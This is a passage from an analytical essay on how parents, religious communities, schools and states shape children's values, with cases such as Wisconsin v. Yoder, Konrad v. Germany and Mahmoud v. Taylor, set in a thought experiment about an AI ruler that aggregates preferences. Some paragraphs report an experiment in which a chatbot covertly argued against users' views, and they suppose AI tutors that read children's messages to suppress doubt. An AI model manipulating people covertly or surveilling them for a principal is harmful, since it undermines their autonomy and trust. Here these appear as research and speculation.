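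The proportion explained by upbringing changes with age and circumstances. For 18-year-olds living with parents who always or never voted, upbringing explained all of the resemblance. For 50-year-olds who had left home and whose parents had voted irregularly, it explained none. If opinions followed the same pattern, parents would have the most influence over the youngest adults.

The Swedish result also shows an inequality that an AI ruler could remove. In an ordinary democracy, the children of non-voters lose influence because they tend not to vote either. A ruler that found out everybody's preferences could count theirs without a vote, although it would still be counting whatever their parents had taught them to want.

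Twin studies attribute less influence to parents. They compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half, and the better ones also include parents and other siblings. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) uses data from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and firm order. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy of groups with one's own near the top. Parents influenced their children's right-wing authoritarianism beyond passing on genes, but their non-genetic effect on social dominance orientation was negligible.

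Kandler and colleagues suggest that authoritarian attitudes concern cohesion within a group, so parents have many occasions to teach them in family life, while people learn about rivalry between groups mostly outside the home. The surroundings that twins shared only with each other, and not with their parents or other siblings, mattered for authoritarianism at ages 21 and 27 but not at 15. This may reflect common friends or the twins' influence on each other. The study measured each attitude with only four survey questions, and their reliability was rather low, so the contrast needs to be tested again with better measures.

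The same study shows why it is so hard to separate the effects of genes and upbringing in ordinary families. Parents genetically inclined towards authority tend to run stricter homes, so their children both inherit the inclination and learn it at home. After correcting for measurement error, Kandler and colleagues attribute 17% of the variation in authoritarianism to this overlap, which cannot be assigned to genes or upbringing alone.

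Twin and adoption studies conflict on whether upbringing affects political participation. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, a study of twins and their families, found "virtually no effects" of the environment parents provide. It also cited adoption studies that found substantial effects on voting and running for office. Differences in age, country and method could each explain the conflict. Until it is resolved, any estimate of how much of the resemblance between parents and children comes from upbringing is a judgement.

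Genes and upbringing both make children resemble their parents politically, but they affect the preferences an AI ruler aggregates in different ways. When two groups compete by putting effort into passing on their values, only upbringing matters, because parents can't try harder at passing on genes. A group with larger families benefits from both, since children who take after their parents for any reason add to the group's share. A government that moved children to other homes could change only the part of the resemblance that comes from upbringing.

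If influence passed only from one generation to the next, a correlation of 0.3 between parent and child would shrink to 0.09 for grandchildren and 0.027 for great-grandchildren. *The Perpetuity of the Past* (Lindgren and Oskarsson, 2022) traced Swedish voting records across up to four generations and found considerably larger correlations with grandparents and great-grandparents than this pattern predicts. Both genes and socialisation contributed. Grandparents also mattered more when the parents did not vote, so a grandparent who votes can partly compensate. But Tamariz and colleagues found no statistically significant direct link between grandparents and students on religion or politics, only an indirect one through the parents. If the Swedish pattern also holds for values, a group's preferences may last longer than the one-generation equation predicts.

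### Schools as part of society at large

If τ is 0.2, four fifths of what forms a child's values lies outside the parents' efforts. Bisin and Verdier's model treats this as copying a random adult, but somebody chooses the textbooks. Suppose parents in both groups transmit at 0.2, so that their efforts cancel, and a new curriculum favours A. Suppose also that a tenth of the children whom parents do not win over follow the curriculum and not a random adult. A's share then rises from 40% to

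0.40 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.448

The last factor is 0.6 because 60% of those children would otherwise have copied an adult from B. A's parents would gain exactly as much if they passed on their values at a rate of 0.2 and B's parents did nothing. The curriculum produces the same gain even though B's parents are trying as hard as A's, because both groups' children use the same books.

It is hard to test whether real curricula change students' political views, because governments usually change the books for everyone at once. China's provinces, however, introduced new politics textbooks for senior secondary schools in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these differences in timing to compare students who had studied the new books with those who had studied the old ones. They read government documents to identify the reform's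 aims, then surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. Students who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably, held different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets, largely as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed.

This is good evidence that a state can shift opinions through schools, but it probably shows the process at its most effective. Students who got into Peking University had learnt their textbooks unusually well, and the survey reached them only a few years later. The survey cannot show whether the change lasted to age 40, or how large it would have been if parents and newspapers had openly contradicted the textbooks.

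Some American schools had the opposite effect. After the First World War, several states banned German from their schools to speed up the assimilation of German Americans, but the bans strengthened the ethnic identity of the children affected. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, followed these children into adulthood and found that they were less likely than comparable German Americans to volunteer for the US forces in the Second World War, more likely to marry within their ethnic group and more likely to give their children distinctly German names.

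In the model's terms, German parents may have responded to a hostile school by raising their τ, or the children may have held on more tightly to an identity they saw as under attack. Either would reduce the gain that the simple sum predicts. The Chinese reform changed what a whole generation read about its government, whereas the American ban singled out a minority and its language. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a curriculum is more likely to work when families don't see it as aimed at them.

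### Forced assimilation and closed communities

Some governments have tried to remove parents' influence altogether. Baum lists "forcibly assimilate rivals" among ways to manipulate an AI that follows society's values. He classes it under measurement rather than standing because the victims survive and are still counted, but their recorded preferences change. Killing a rival group reduces the number of people who hold its values, while assimilating its children can also add supporters to the other side.

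From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada's federal government funded residential schools for Indigenous children. Churches ran most of the schools, which at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended. From 1920 the law allowed officials to compel attendance. Many schools punished children for speaking their own languages. *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, 2015) concluded that the purpose was to break the link between children and their families' culture, and called the policy cultural genocide.

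The policy tried to set the parents' τ at zero, and it did enormous and lasting damage. Languages lost speakers, thousands of children died, and many survivors became parents without having been raised in a family themselves. But although the schools controlled children day and night for most of the year, they could not make those children want what the policy's designers intended once they were adults. Indigenous nations survived, and former students' lawsuits led to the settlement that created the commission.

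A ruler that began aggregating preferences now could not know what the same people would have wanted without forced schooling. Baum makes a similar point about earlier killings. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value than others do on nature and future generations for their own sake, so the violence that reduced their numbers has made humanity's combined values less concerned with both. Forced schooling of the survivors adds to this bias.

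Closed religious communities show how strongly parents can shape their children when the whole community supports them. About 85% of Amish children remain Amish as adults, and hardly anyone joins from outside, so the share who are Amish as adults is about 85 percentage points higher among Amish children than among others. Treating that gap as a transmission rate gives a τ of about 0.85, which is twice the highest estimate for American party loyalty and more than four times the Australian figure for politics.

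The 0.85 reflects the influence of both the family and the community. A child whom Amish parents fail to persuade still has Amish neighbours, teachers and likely marriage partners to copy, rather than random Americans. Leaving can mean losing a home, a livelihood and most of one's friends. Some people may stay for that reason, so a ruler that read preferences accurately might find less agreement among them than the church's membership suggests. If the people least suited to Amish life leave in every generation, those who remain become more likely to have children who will be content there.

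Joining a church also differs from holding a political opinion. An Amish adult might want nothing from a ruler except to be left alone. In the arithmetic, the 85% is best read as the rate at which a closed community can pass on a way of life, and as an upper estimate of the rate at which it passes on any related policy preference.

### Could AI isolate a child more completely?

The Amish achieve their rate through a great deal of communal work. In 2025 an AI safety researcher argued that AI could make it easy for anyone who wants isolation to achieve it almost completely. The researcher set aside some worse outcomes by assuming that AI systems do not seize power, that power stays spread among many people, and that most people share in the wealth AI creates. The researcher also assumed that no central authority decides how far AI may help people shut out other views.

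Today, parents who want to shield their children from outside ideas have to check books and websites, find alternative teaching materials and live near families who think as they do. An AI could write a library of novels that suit the family's beliefs and are as entertaining as bestsellers. It could teach advanced mathematics well without ever mentioning evolution. It could read all of a child's messages and respond as soon as a doubt appeared. A closed upbringing would also disadvantage children less, because a young person who doesn't need a job loses little by lacking the qualifications that outsiders value.

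On this argument, parents would also have better reasons to want isolation. AI would produce more addictive media, make ideas go in and out of fashion faster, and make it worthwhile to design a manipulation strategy for each individual. If medicine greatly extended life, the elders who made a community's rules might never hand over control to a younger generation. People also would not necessarily choose openness after thinking it over. If an AI tells someone that the faith central to their identity is unfounded, they may well switch to a different AI.

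The last starting assumption fails in a society with an AI ruler, because the ruler is a central authority. What it allows tutors and filters to do would depend on the preferences it combines. Isolation could become nearly complete only if the ruler permitted it.

The evidence on families raises a further doubt, because parents fail to pass on their politics for more than one reason. About a third of the children in Ojeda and Hatemi's second survey did not know their mother's party, and an AI tutor could tell them. But 27% of those who did know rejected it. If every child knew and 27% still rejected it, the resemblance between mothers and children, after allowing for chance matches, would correspond to a τ of just under 0.6. That is well above the 0.22 to 0.42 in the same data, but far from complete. To increase it further, an AI would have to make children want to agree. The follow-up study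 links that willingness to closeness with the parents, which constant surveillance might damage.

A tutor that filtered out rival ideas might also reduce rejection, since education seems to encourage it. This is probably the best empirical support for the argument. The backlash among German Americans is evidence against it. Although they were reacting to the state rather than their parents, they show that children can respond to pressure by moving away from whoever applies it. A fifteen-year-old who discovers that an AI has been reading her messages for signs of doubt might do the same.

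AI could also make it easier to leave a closed community. Someone who leaves today may have little schooling, no savings and nobody to stay with. In the future that the argument describes, the same person would have an income, and a patient, expert AI tutor could teach them whatever the community had left out. AI might also replace an isolated family's teachers and entertainment more easily than it could replace the neighbours, friends and marriage partners who help the Amish keep their young people. Whether AI raises retention would then depend a good deal on whether children could use a system that their parents did not control.

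How persuasive AI can be is a separate question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

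The first figure is evidence against the fear that every piece of AI-made media will change what people want without their noticing, which weakens one reason for isolating children. It also suggests that slipping the family's beliefs into novels and mathematics lessons may achieve less than parents hope. The second figure suggests that a tutor working for the parents could have more influence, because it could argue openly and the child would have fewer opposing arguments to compare with what it said.

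Results on adults' policy opinions can't settle how an AI tutor would affect children. The chatbot was trying to change views the participants already had, whereas a tutor would reach a six-year-old before those views had formed. Adults in the experiment could also hear about the policy from other people and the news, while an isolated child could not. Eight weeks is short compared with twelve years of schooling, and opinion on one economic policy is less central to most people than religion or loyalty to a group. A 21-point shift after one conversation might also fade before a child grew up. No experiment has raised children with an AI tutor under their parents' control and measured their politics at 30, so estimates have to rest on the older evidence about families.

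### A range for the transmission rate

In ordinary families, estimates based on the resemblance between parents' and children's political opinions run from about 0.2 to a little under 0.5. Upbringing accounts for perhaps half to two thirds of that, though twin studies suggest a smaller share. A reasonable range for τ is therefore 0.1 to 0.3, with 0.2 as a middle value. For religion the resemblance is greater, at 0.4 to 0.6, but genes seem to account for more of it, which suggests a τ of 0.2 to 0.4. For closed communities, a τ of 0.7 to 0.85 seems fair, counting the community's efforts along with the parents'.

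The table uses the day-of-rest society again. A starts with 40% of adults, all families are the same size, and B's parents make no effort.

| A's transmission rate | Where it might apply | A's share after one generation | Generations until A has a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Politics, low estimate | 42.4% | 5 |
| 0.2 | Politics, middle estimate | 44.8% | 3 |
| 0.3 | Politics, high estimate | 47.2% | 2 |
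| 0.5 | The value used earlier | 52% | 1 |
| 0.85 | A closed community | 60.4% | 1 |

Under the averaging rule, A's parents would shift the outcome by two to seven points in a generation, not twelve. Under majority rule, they would usually not change it at all in their own children's lifetime. Even these estimates are high, because B's parents would normally pass on their values too. If A transmits at 0.3 and B at 0.2, only the difference of 0.1 counts, and A needs five generations to reach a majority, which is longer than most political disputes last in the same form.

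Lower rates also narrow the range of group sizes over which expectations can be self-fulfilling in Bisin and Verdier's model. If an A parent who expects to win when A has 40% chooses a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.5, parents must value a like-minded child less, or find effort more burdensome, than the earlier example assumed. The threshold below which a group gives up then rises from about 38% to about 45%. A is below it at 40%, so no forecast by the ruler could make its parents' efforts worthwhile. Expectations could still decide the outcome between groups that were already almost equal.

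Organisation matters more than these averages suggest. If a church raised all its families to a τ of 0.85 and the other side did nothing, a group could grow from about 32% of the population to a majority in one generation. The church would have to turn a third of the population into something like the Amish, which nobody has done on that scale, but the calculation shows why people who can build a community around a child have the most to gain. Control of the curriculum may matter as much. At a τ of 0.2, a school system needs only a tenth of the influence outside the family to match everything A's parents could achieve unopposed.

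If AI did raise transmission rates, the effect would depend on who used it. A group with 40% of the population that raised its rate to 0.6 while the other side's stayed at zero would make up 54% of the next generation. If both sides reached 0.6, neither would gain, but differences in family size would matter much more. The 10% group described earlier, with three times as many children per adult, would grow to 13% in one generation at a τ of 0.2 and to 19% at 0.6. The same concern appears in the 2025 argument about isolation, which discusses limiting the vote to people already alive because power would otherwise pass to whoever had the most descendants.

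## What parents, religious communities and states each claim over schooling

In disputes over schooling, parents talk about their children's good, churches about duties to God, and governments about preparing citizens. People who worry that power might pass to whoever has the most descendants treat children as a political resource, but few of those who fight over schools think of them that way. Their arguments developed when nobody could measure how much say over the law came from raising a child. Each argument can be tested by asking whether it would still justify control over a child's schooling if that control also gave whoever held it more say in later public decisions.

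### Parents and the goods of family life

In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift start from a child's need for a close, loving relationship with an adult who knows her well and has authority over her. The adult also gains something from this relationship that no other provides. That closeness is hard to achieve if the parent hides what matters most to her. A mother who prays every night can't hide this from her son without keeping him at a distance, and he will pick up some of her religion by living with her. Brighouse and Swift accept this influence as a by-product of a relationship that is good for the child, but they don't derive from it a general right for parents to make their children resemble them.

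*Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025) describes a 2020 paper in which Swift takes a stricter view than before, arguing that parents may pass on religious views only as far as their relationship with the child requires. An atheist father who would feel like a stranger to his daughter if she didn't know his outlook may tell her about it, even though she may well become an atheist too. But he should not set out to make her one because he thinks atheism is true.

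The argument from family life passes the test fairly easily. Parents gain influence only as a side effect of something the child needs, and families in every group gain it on the same terms. It would be perverse to keep a boy from his mother because he might come to share her opinion about shop hours. But the argument justifies much less than parents usually ask for. It supports prayers at bedtime, but a religious school needs a separate argument. It also doesn't address the advantage of groups with larger families.

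Hohl discusses three other philosophers who give parents more say. Colin Macleod argues that part of the value of being a parent is "creative self-extension", the prospect of passing on one's idea of a good life. He lets parents provisionally favour their own view, as long as they don't shield the child from other influences or from criticism of that view. Tim Fowler starts from the child's well-being. He argues that since somebody will influence her anyway, her parents should steer her away from empty ways of living, such as a life spent shopping. Andrew Franklin-Hall argues that parents bear much of the responsibility for the views their children come to hold, and that this gives them the privilege of guiding their children towards views the parents believe are true.

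This test weakens Macleod's argument most. A parent's wish for their values to live on in a daughter seems harmless when it mainly affects her. Once her preferences help set the law for strangers, the parent's wish for self-extension is partly a wish to have their own opinions counted twice. Swift had already called this justification of parenthood "inappropriately self-serving", even without considering such a political benefit.

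Fowler's argument is stronger if parents are good judges of how to live. Hohl doubts that they can judge well on the questions that divide people most, such as whether a religious life is better than a secular one. A government confident of its own judgement could also use Fowler's reasoning against parents. Franklin-Hall's appeal to responsibility supports other people's claims as well as parents'. If a child's views will bind other people, her parents have more reason to guide her carefully, but those people also have more reason to want a say.

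### Clayton's objection and Hohl's reply

Matthew Clayton, a political philosopher, thinks parents should not enrol children in any doctrine about how to live on which reasonable people differ, such as a religion, veganism or its meat-eating opposite. A young child cannot consent to being made a Catholic or a vegan, and the adult she becomes may resent that somebody decided it for her. Clayton compares the child to a patient in a coma. A surgeon who thinks the patient would look better with a different nose should wait until he wakes up and ask him. Clayton also likens parents to a state, because both have coercive power over people who never chose it and both affect those people's whole lives. He concludes that parents should observe the same neutrality that liberals expect of governments.

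Clayton's rule applies to parents' reasons more than to what they do. If one family gives its children meat to provide a balanced diet and another does so to produce committed meat-eaters, only the second does wrong. Parents may even use a religious school, for instance because it is close to home, but not because it teaches their religion. Hohl calls Clayton's and Swift's positions "exclusion views" because they require parents to exclude their own belief in something from their reasons for exposing a child to it.

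If children's values carry political weight, Clayton's comparison between parents and the state fits better. But his rule is poorly suited to limiting that weight. A girl whose parents chose a Catholic school because it was nearest may grow up as devout as a classmate whose parents chose it for the catechism, and an AI ruler would record the same preferences in both. Every parent could follow Clayton's rule while some groups passed on their values far more successfully than others.

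Hohl accepts that a child's independence matters but denies that it requires this much restraint. Unlike the man in the coma, who takes no part in his operation, a four-year-old asks who made God and argues with the answer. Hohl argues that parents may not try to *control* which values the child ends up with, but they may try to *influence* her, which means presenting a view as the right one while leaving it to her whether to adopt it. A parent who respects the child's independence in this way encourages questions, tells the truth about the view and its rivals, and speaks respectfully of people who live differently. He doesn't punish the child for disagreeing or make her pretend to agree.

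A small child depends so heavily on her parents that she may be unable to resist even gentle persuasion. Hohl therefore adds that parents must make sure the child has other significant influences that they don't control. The account is meant for children too young to judge such matters for themselves, and Hohl doesn't count teenagers among them.

These conditions are stricter than they look. Hohl rules out schooling that aims at the adoption of a particular faith, and objects to families in which small children pray and attend services and so become Christians before they realise it. Many religious parents would reply that people normally come to a faith this way, by practising it first and understanding it later. Hohl answers that children ask philosophical questions earlier than adults tend to assume, and that parents can respond without pretending to know everything. That is true of many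 children, but it won't satisfy parents for whom faith is mainly a way of living together. They would see the conditions as a demand to raise their children as liberals.

Hohl's account deals with the political effect better than the exclusion views do, because a requirement to admit outside influences changes results as well as motives. Parents who can't shut out those influences will find it hard to pass on their beliefs at the rate a closed community does. But these are moral duties, and Hohl leaves open whether the state should enforce them. Without enforcement, groups whose parents fulfilled the duties would lose political influence to groups whose parents ignored them.

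### Religious communities and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

A religious community can base its claim over schooling on its members' liberty or on its own survival. Many Christians, Jews and Muslims consider teaching their children the faith a religious duty, so a state that obstructs the teaching interferes with the parents' own religious practice. The argument from survival is that a community that makes few converts will disappear if its children don't join, and its members will lose a way of life they can't keep up alone.

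Tampio, in *Time for Religion*, defends the schools of New York's Haredim. Some dissatisfied graduates, the state's education department and several liberal theorists want these schools to spend more time on secular subjects. Tampio takes up the philosopher Horace Kallen's case against the American melting pot and argues that liberal states should be generous towards ways of life that aren't liberal. He makes exceptions for communities that systematically abuse children or endanger public safety. Otherwise, he argues, the state should tolerate schooling that outsiders consider a waste of time.

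American arguments about such schools usually go back to the Amish. In an interview with EdChoice, *Religious Liberty and Education*, the political theorist Rita Koganzon notes that *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) raises problems very similar to those of New York's Hasidic schools. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Jonas Yoder and two other Amish fathers kept their children at home after the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, and the state prosecuted them. The fathers objected that high school would surround the children with worldly values and take them away from the community at the age when they had to learn the work of an Amish farmer or housewife.

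The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. As the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* explains, the Court weighed the state's interest in educating citizens against parents' traditional interest in their children's religious upbringing. It gave the state's interest little weight in this case because only a year or two of schooling was in dispute. Laws requiring school beyond the eighth grade were less than 60 years old, and the Amish had supported themselves and kept out of trouble for nearly three centuries. The justices also accepted evidence that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish church community in the United States.

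Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, arguing that the wishes of Frieda Yoder, one of the pupils, should decide her case. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, describes Douglas as a defender of children's neglected rights and notes that his opinion led three colleagues to disagree explicitly. According to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, Potter Stewart and William Brennan replied that nothing in the record showed that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents'. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the majority answered that the case concerned the parents' freedom of religion and not the children's.

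The Court considered the children's later lives. Morgan notes that Justice Byron White pointed to the many Amish who leave the church as adults and must make their way in the wider world. The Court also asked whether Amish adults would carry out the duties of citizens, but not how many of them there would be or what they would want from the government. The political theorist Stephen Macedo defended the ruling in 1995 partly because the Amish "keep to themselves". If that is why an exemption is acceptable, the exemption depends on the group having little effect on outsiders.

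The argument from religious liberty does not depend on what the child later wants from a ruler. A father who teaches his son to keep the day of rest because God commands it is practising his religion, and his duty to do so doesn't lapse because it has a political side effect. But a community could be fully free to teach its children to keep the day without having any claim to close everyone else's shops.

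Survival is a weaker basis for a religious community's claim over schooling than it first appears. Amish families have about five children, so the group would stay the same size if it kept two out of every five. It keeps 85% or more, which roughly doubles its numbers in each generation. An argument from survival can justify the schooling needed to retain 40% of the children, but not the further retention that would raise the group's share of influence under an AI ruler.

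A defender could answer that no community can control exactly how many of its young people stay. If three in five left, leaving would become normal, marriages would be harder to arrange, and those who had stayed might soon leave too. This is plausible for a community that depends on neighbours helping one another, but it shows only that the group needs a margin of safety, not that it needs to grow. Tampio's exceptions don't cover growth, since a community can treat its children well, endanger nobody and still gain enough influence to change how outsiders live. The Amish mostly want exemptions, whereas Group A in the day-of-rest society wants a law for everybody, so its claim to be left alone with its children is less convincing.

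### States and *Konrad v. Germany*

Of the three claimants, only the state openly argues from politics. Today's pupils will help govern everyone else, who therefore have an interest in how they turn out. On this view, schools should teach children enough to understand public questions and give them practice dealing with people who disagree with them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar argument in 2025, writing that public schools give children of every faith a chance to practise living in a multicultural society.

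Some theorists want the state to do more. Corey Brettschneider argues that a liberal state has the right to try to transform certain beliefs, including religious ones. Spinner-Halev (2011) responds to him in *A Restrained View of Transformation* and, as its title indicates, would limit such efforts. An essay published by the Hoover Institution complains that most political theorists would at least welcome having public schools correct the beliefs of devout families' children. Its author is a critic of those theorists, so "most" is best not taken as a count.

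The European Court of Human Rights considered the state's claim over schooling in 2006, in the case of Fritz and Marianna Konrad, who belonged to a Bible-centred Christian community in Herbolzheim, in south-western Germany. They objected to sex education, to violence among pupils, and to the witches and dwarfs in the fairy tales that schools used. They taught their children, Rebekka and Josua, at home with materials from an institution in Siegen that the state did not recognise as a school. The education authorities and every German court the parents turned to refused to exempt the children from primary school.

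The German appeal court in Baden-Württemberg treated school's role in bringing together children from every background as more important than how much the children learned at home. The Konrads had said openly that they wanted to avoid regular contact of that kind. The judges did not claim that the children were learning less at home. The Federal Constitutional Court added that society had an interest in preventing "parallel societies" based on separate convictions, reasoning that minorities should not be excluded or exclude themselves.

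In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights declared a family's complaint about Germany's rule on home education inadmissible. Under the European Convention, parents' convictions deserve respect only where they don't conflict with the child's right to education. European countries disagreed about home education, so Germany had some freedom to choose its own rule, and the parents could still teach their religion after school and at weekends.

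Rebekka and Josua were themselves applicants and asked for the same thing as their parents. The judges conceded that, formally, nobody could say the parents were imposing their convictions against the children's will. But they set the point aside because they considered the children too young to foresee what home education would mean for them. The children's support therefore made no difference in Strasbourg, although the parents in the Wisconsin case had benefited from their children's silence.

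*Konrad* comes closest, of the judgments discussed here, to considering a group's political future. The phrase "parallel societies" expresses a fear about what a separate community might do to the common one. The European Court of Human Rights supported this reasoning by citing its 2003 judgment on the Welfare Party, an Islamist party that Turkey had dissolved, but it cited the case only for a general statement about pluralism. The Konrads were one home-schooling family in a small town, hardly a threat to German democracy, and the court did not estimate how large or influential their community might become.

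The Strasbourg judges asked only whether the German courts could reasonably presume that home education produces worse citizens, and found that the presumption was "not erroneous". The ban has lasted. Reimer, in *School attendance as a civic duty v. home education*, writes that German courts usually put the state's mandate to educate above the parents' constitutional right, and that exceptions are rare. Strasbourg Observers (2019) discuss a later case in which German authorities had temporarily taken away part of home-schooling parents' authority. The family objected to the removal but could not reopen the question of the ban, which *Konrad* and an earlier decision had settled.

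The test strengthens the state's case for teaching children to understand policies but weakens its case for teaching them what to conclude. If an AI ruler will count a girl's preferences, the people who must live with the result have good reason to want her to understand what a policy would do and to have met somebody who opposes it, but they don't have the same reason to want her to reach a particular conclusion. A school that teaches conclusions lets the people now in power pick the preferences that will later decide whether their policies continue. They may suspect the Konrads' church of seeking the same advantage on a much smaller scale.

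In practice, it is difficult to teach the skills of citizenship without favouring anyone. A class could study a day-of-rest law by working out who gains and who loses, with each pupil arguing both sides, which is much fairer than using a textbook that praises the current policy. But a family like the Konrads would consider the mixing of children harmful in itself, because they expect friendships with outsiders to weaken the faith. Even if the state keeps its opinions out of the lesson, it can still shift the balance between groups by requiring everyone to attend.

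### Opting out of a shared classroom

The storybook dispute in Montgomery County, Maryland, involved parents who wanted to keep their children in public school but have them excused from some lessons. In the 2022–23 school year, the county's board of education approved a set of books with gay and transgender characters for elementary school English classes. In one, a prince marries a knight. In another, a girl worries that her favourite uncle won't have time for her after he marries his boyfriend. At first, parents could have their children excused, but within a year the board withdrew the option, saying that schools could not manage the growing number of requests without disrupting classes. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox Christian parents sued.

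The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the parents in *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025). Relying on *Yoder*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a government burdens parents' religious practice when it makes their children sit through teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" what the parents wish to instil. The board could do this only if it had an exceptionally strong reason and no less burdensome way to act on it. It already excused pupils from sex education, so the majority did not believe that excusing them from the storybooks would be unworkable. Until the lawsuit ended, the board had to warn the parents before using the books and let their children leave.

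The majority read *Yoder* as a win for the Amish because school would have put their children under pressure to conform, and it applied the same principle to a picture book that presents a same-sex wedding as a cause for celebration. Sotomayor replied that the Amish won because the law forced them to violate their religion by sending their children away during the years when children had to join the community's work, whereas reading a book aloud forced nobody to violate theirs. She warned that other parents could now object to lessons on evolution or on women's achievements, and that schools short of money would drop such material to avoid lawsuits.

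Sotomayor was right that the majority had stretched *Yoder* a long way, from excusing children from a year or two of full-time schooling to excusing them from a few story times. But when it was suggested that parents could counter the lessons at home, Alito answered that a six-year-old tends to believe her teacher, and that some of the guidance showed teachers how to correct pupils who repeated what their parents had taught them. Sotomayor replied that this guidance dealt with hurtful remarks and called for respect, not agreement.

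Neither opinion depended on what the children themselves believed. Alito described them as impressionable and trusting, and treated this as a reason to protect their parents' influence. A follower of Clayton would see their impressionability as a reason to limit the influence of both parents and teachers.

When the justices argued about democracy, they discussed only the votes of adults. Sotomayor pointed out that Montgomery County's voters had replaced three board members at the last election and that the schools no longer used two of the books the parents had objected to. She thought elected officials should have been left to settle the dispute. Alito answered that constitutional rights exist for people who can't get their way through elections. Nobody asked how the children might vote in 2040 or whether the lessons would change those votes.

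Commentators disagree about what the ruling will lead to. Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, reads it as a modest defence of pluralism that allows families of different faiths to share a school without letting anyone remove gay and transgender people from the curriculum. Education Next's *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor* sees support for public funding of private schooling, because the majority called it insulting to tell parents to pay for a private school when they already pay taxes for public ones. The two outcomes would affect transmission differently, because an excused child misses a few books and spends the rest of the week with classmates from other backgrounds, while a child in a religious school of the parents' choosing may have almost no such classmates.

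### What changes when an AI ruler counts the results

All three disputes ended in arrangements that the losing side could accept, if not happily. The Amish left school early and asked little of their neighbours. The Konrads had to send their children to school on weekday mornings but kept the evenings and weekends. The parents in Maryland won the right to take their children out of a lesson, but the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that this gave them no control over the curriculum. Each arrangement treats a child's upbringing as mainly the business of the people close to the child.

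That would be harder to believe under an AI ruler that averaged preferences. In the earlier example, a curriculum favouring A raised the group's share from 40% to 44.8%. If every family in B had its children excused, only A's children would hear the lessons, and A's share would reach 41.9%. Excusing B's children would therefore leave the dial almost three points lower. Under majority rule, the dial would stay at 0 either way.

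Three points is not much, but both sides could calculate it. B's parents could describe the curriculum as an attempt to recruit their children's future preferences, and A's leaders could describe the requests to be excused as an attempt to hold on to a bloc. Neither description needs to be true of any particular family, since no couple can noticeably change the aggregate. A father in B may be thinking only about his daughter's soul. But the school board receives four hundred requests like his, and it may respond to their combined effect rather than to his reasons.

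Suspicion of this kind could do harm even where it is mistaken. A board that expected to lose influence might refuse to excuse anyone, and a community that expected the refusal might leave the shared schools. Its children would then grow up with fewer outside influences than if nobody had tried to win them over. German Americans reacted similarly to the school bans on their language.

One reply is that parents in democracies have always influenced future elections, since children often grow up to vote like their parents. Few people propose closing Catholic schools because their pupils might later support Catholic positions on abortion. The United States has protected private religious schools since *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), when the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that would have required nearly all children to attend public school. Catholic schools have not made the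 country a Catholic state, partly because many of their pupils grew up to disagree with the Church.

Democracies do not always live with it calmly, as the Oregon law shows. Fear of parallel societies led Germany to forbid homeschooling like the Konrads', although many of its neighbours allow it. Still, the reply is right about most places most of the time, and the reasons democracies usually stay calm matter because an AI ruler might not share them.

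A vote can't express a separate preference on each subject. A woman whose parents raised her to want a day of rest may also want lower taxes and better hospitals, and the party she chooses may ignore her on the day of rest. Her upbringing then has only a faint influence on the law on that subject. A ruler that knew her preference on every subject would combine each one separately with other citizens' preferences, without diluting the one her parents cared about most.

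Constitutional rights also make it easier for Catholic and secular Americans to tolerate each other's schools, because neither group could use a future majority to ban the other's worship. Alito relied on the same idea when he refused to leave the Maryland parents' claim to school board elections. An AI ruler's designers would determine whether it had any such limits. If it decided everything by combining preferences, the children of other groups could grow up to change any group's freedoms, including its freedom to teach its own children.

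Elected governments also lose office, so if a party uses the schools to improve its own prospects, its successors may change the textbooks back. An AI ruler might run the schools without interruption for as long as it governed, and anyone in a position to undo the curriculum would have been educated under it.

The reply from democracy is strongest for a ruler that uses majority rule, governs people whose parents pass on their beliefs at ordinary rates, and cannot restrict certain liberties, whatever people want. There, a generation of parents' efforts would usually not change the law, and B would have little reason to care what A's children learnt about the day of rest. The reply is weakest for a ruler that averages people's preferences on every question. Under that ruler, the members of B might be willing to let A teach its children that God commands rest, but only if the ruler could never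 close B's shops.

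## When the ruler asks citizens how the next citizens should be taught

Judges decided the disputes over the Yoders, the Konrads and the Maryland storybooks. An AI ruler could settle such disputes the way it settles everything else, by asking citizens what schools should teach and combining their answers. When the children who attend those schools become citizens, the ruler asks them the same question, and their answers depend partly on what the previous generation chose for them.

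### From 52% to 94%

Suppose group A in the day-of-rest society has 52% of adults and group B has 48%. Every adult has one child, and children take after their parents unless school changes their minds. The ruler sets the curriculum by majority rule, so every school teaches A's view. If the schools win over half of B's children, A's share of the next generation is

0.52 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.76

The new majority chooses the same curriculum, and half of the remaining 24% switch to A. A's share rises to 88%, and to 94% a generation later.

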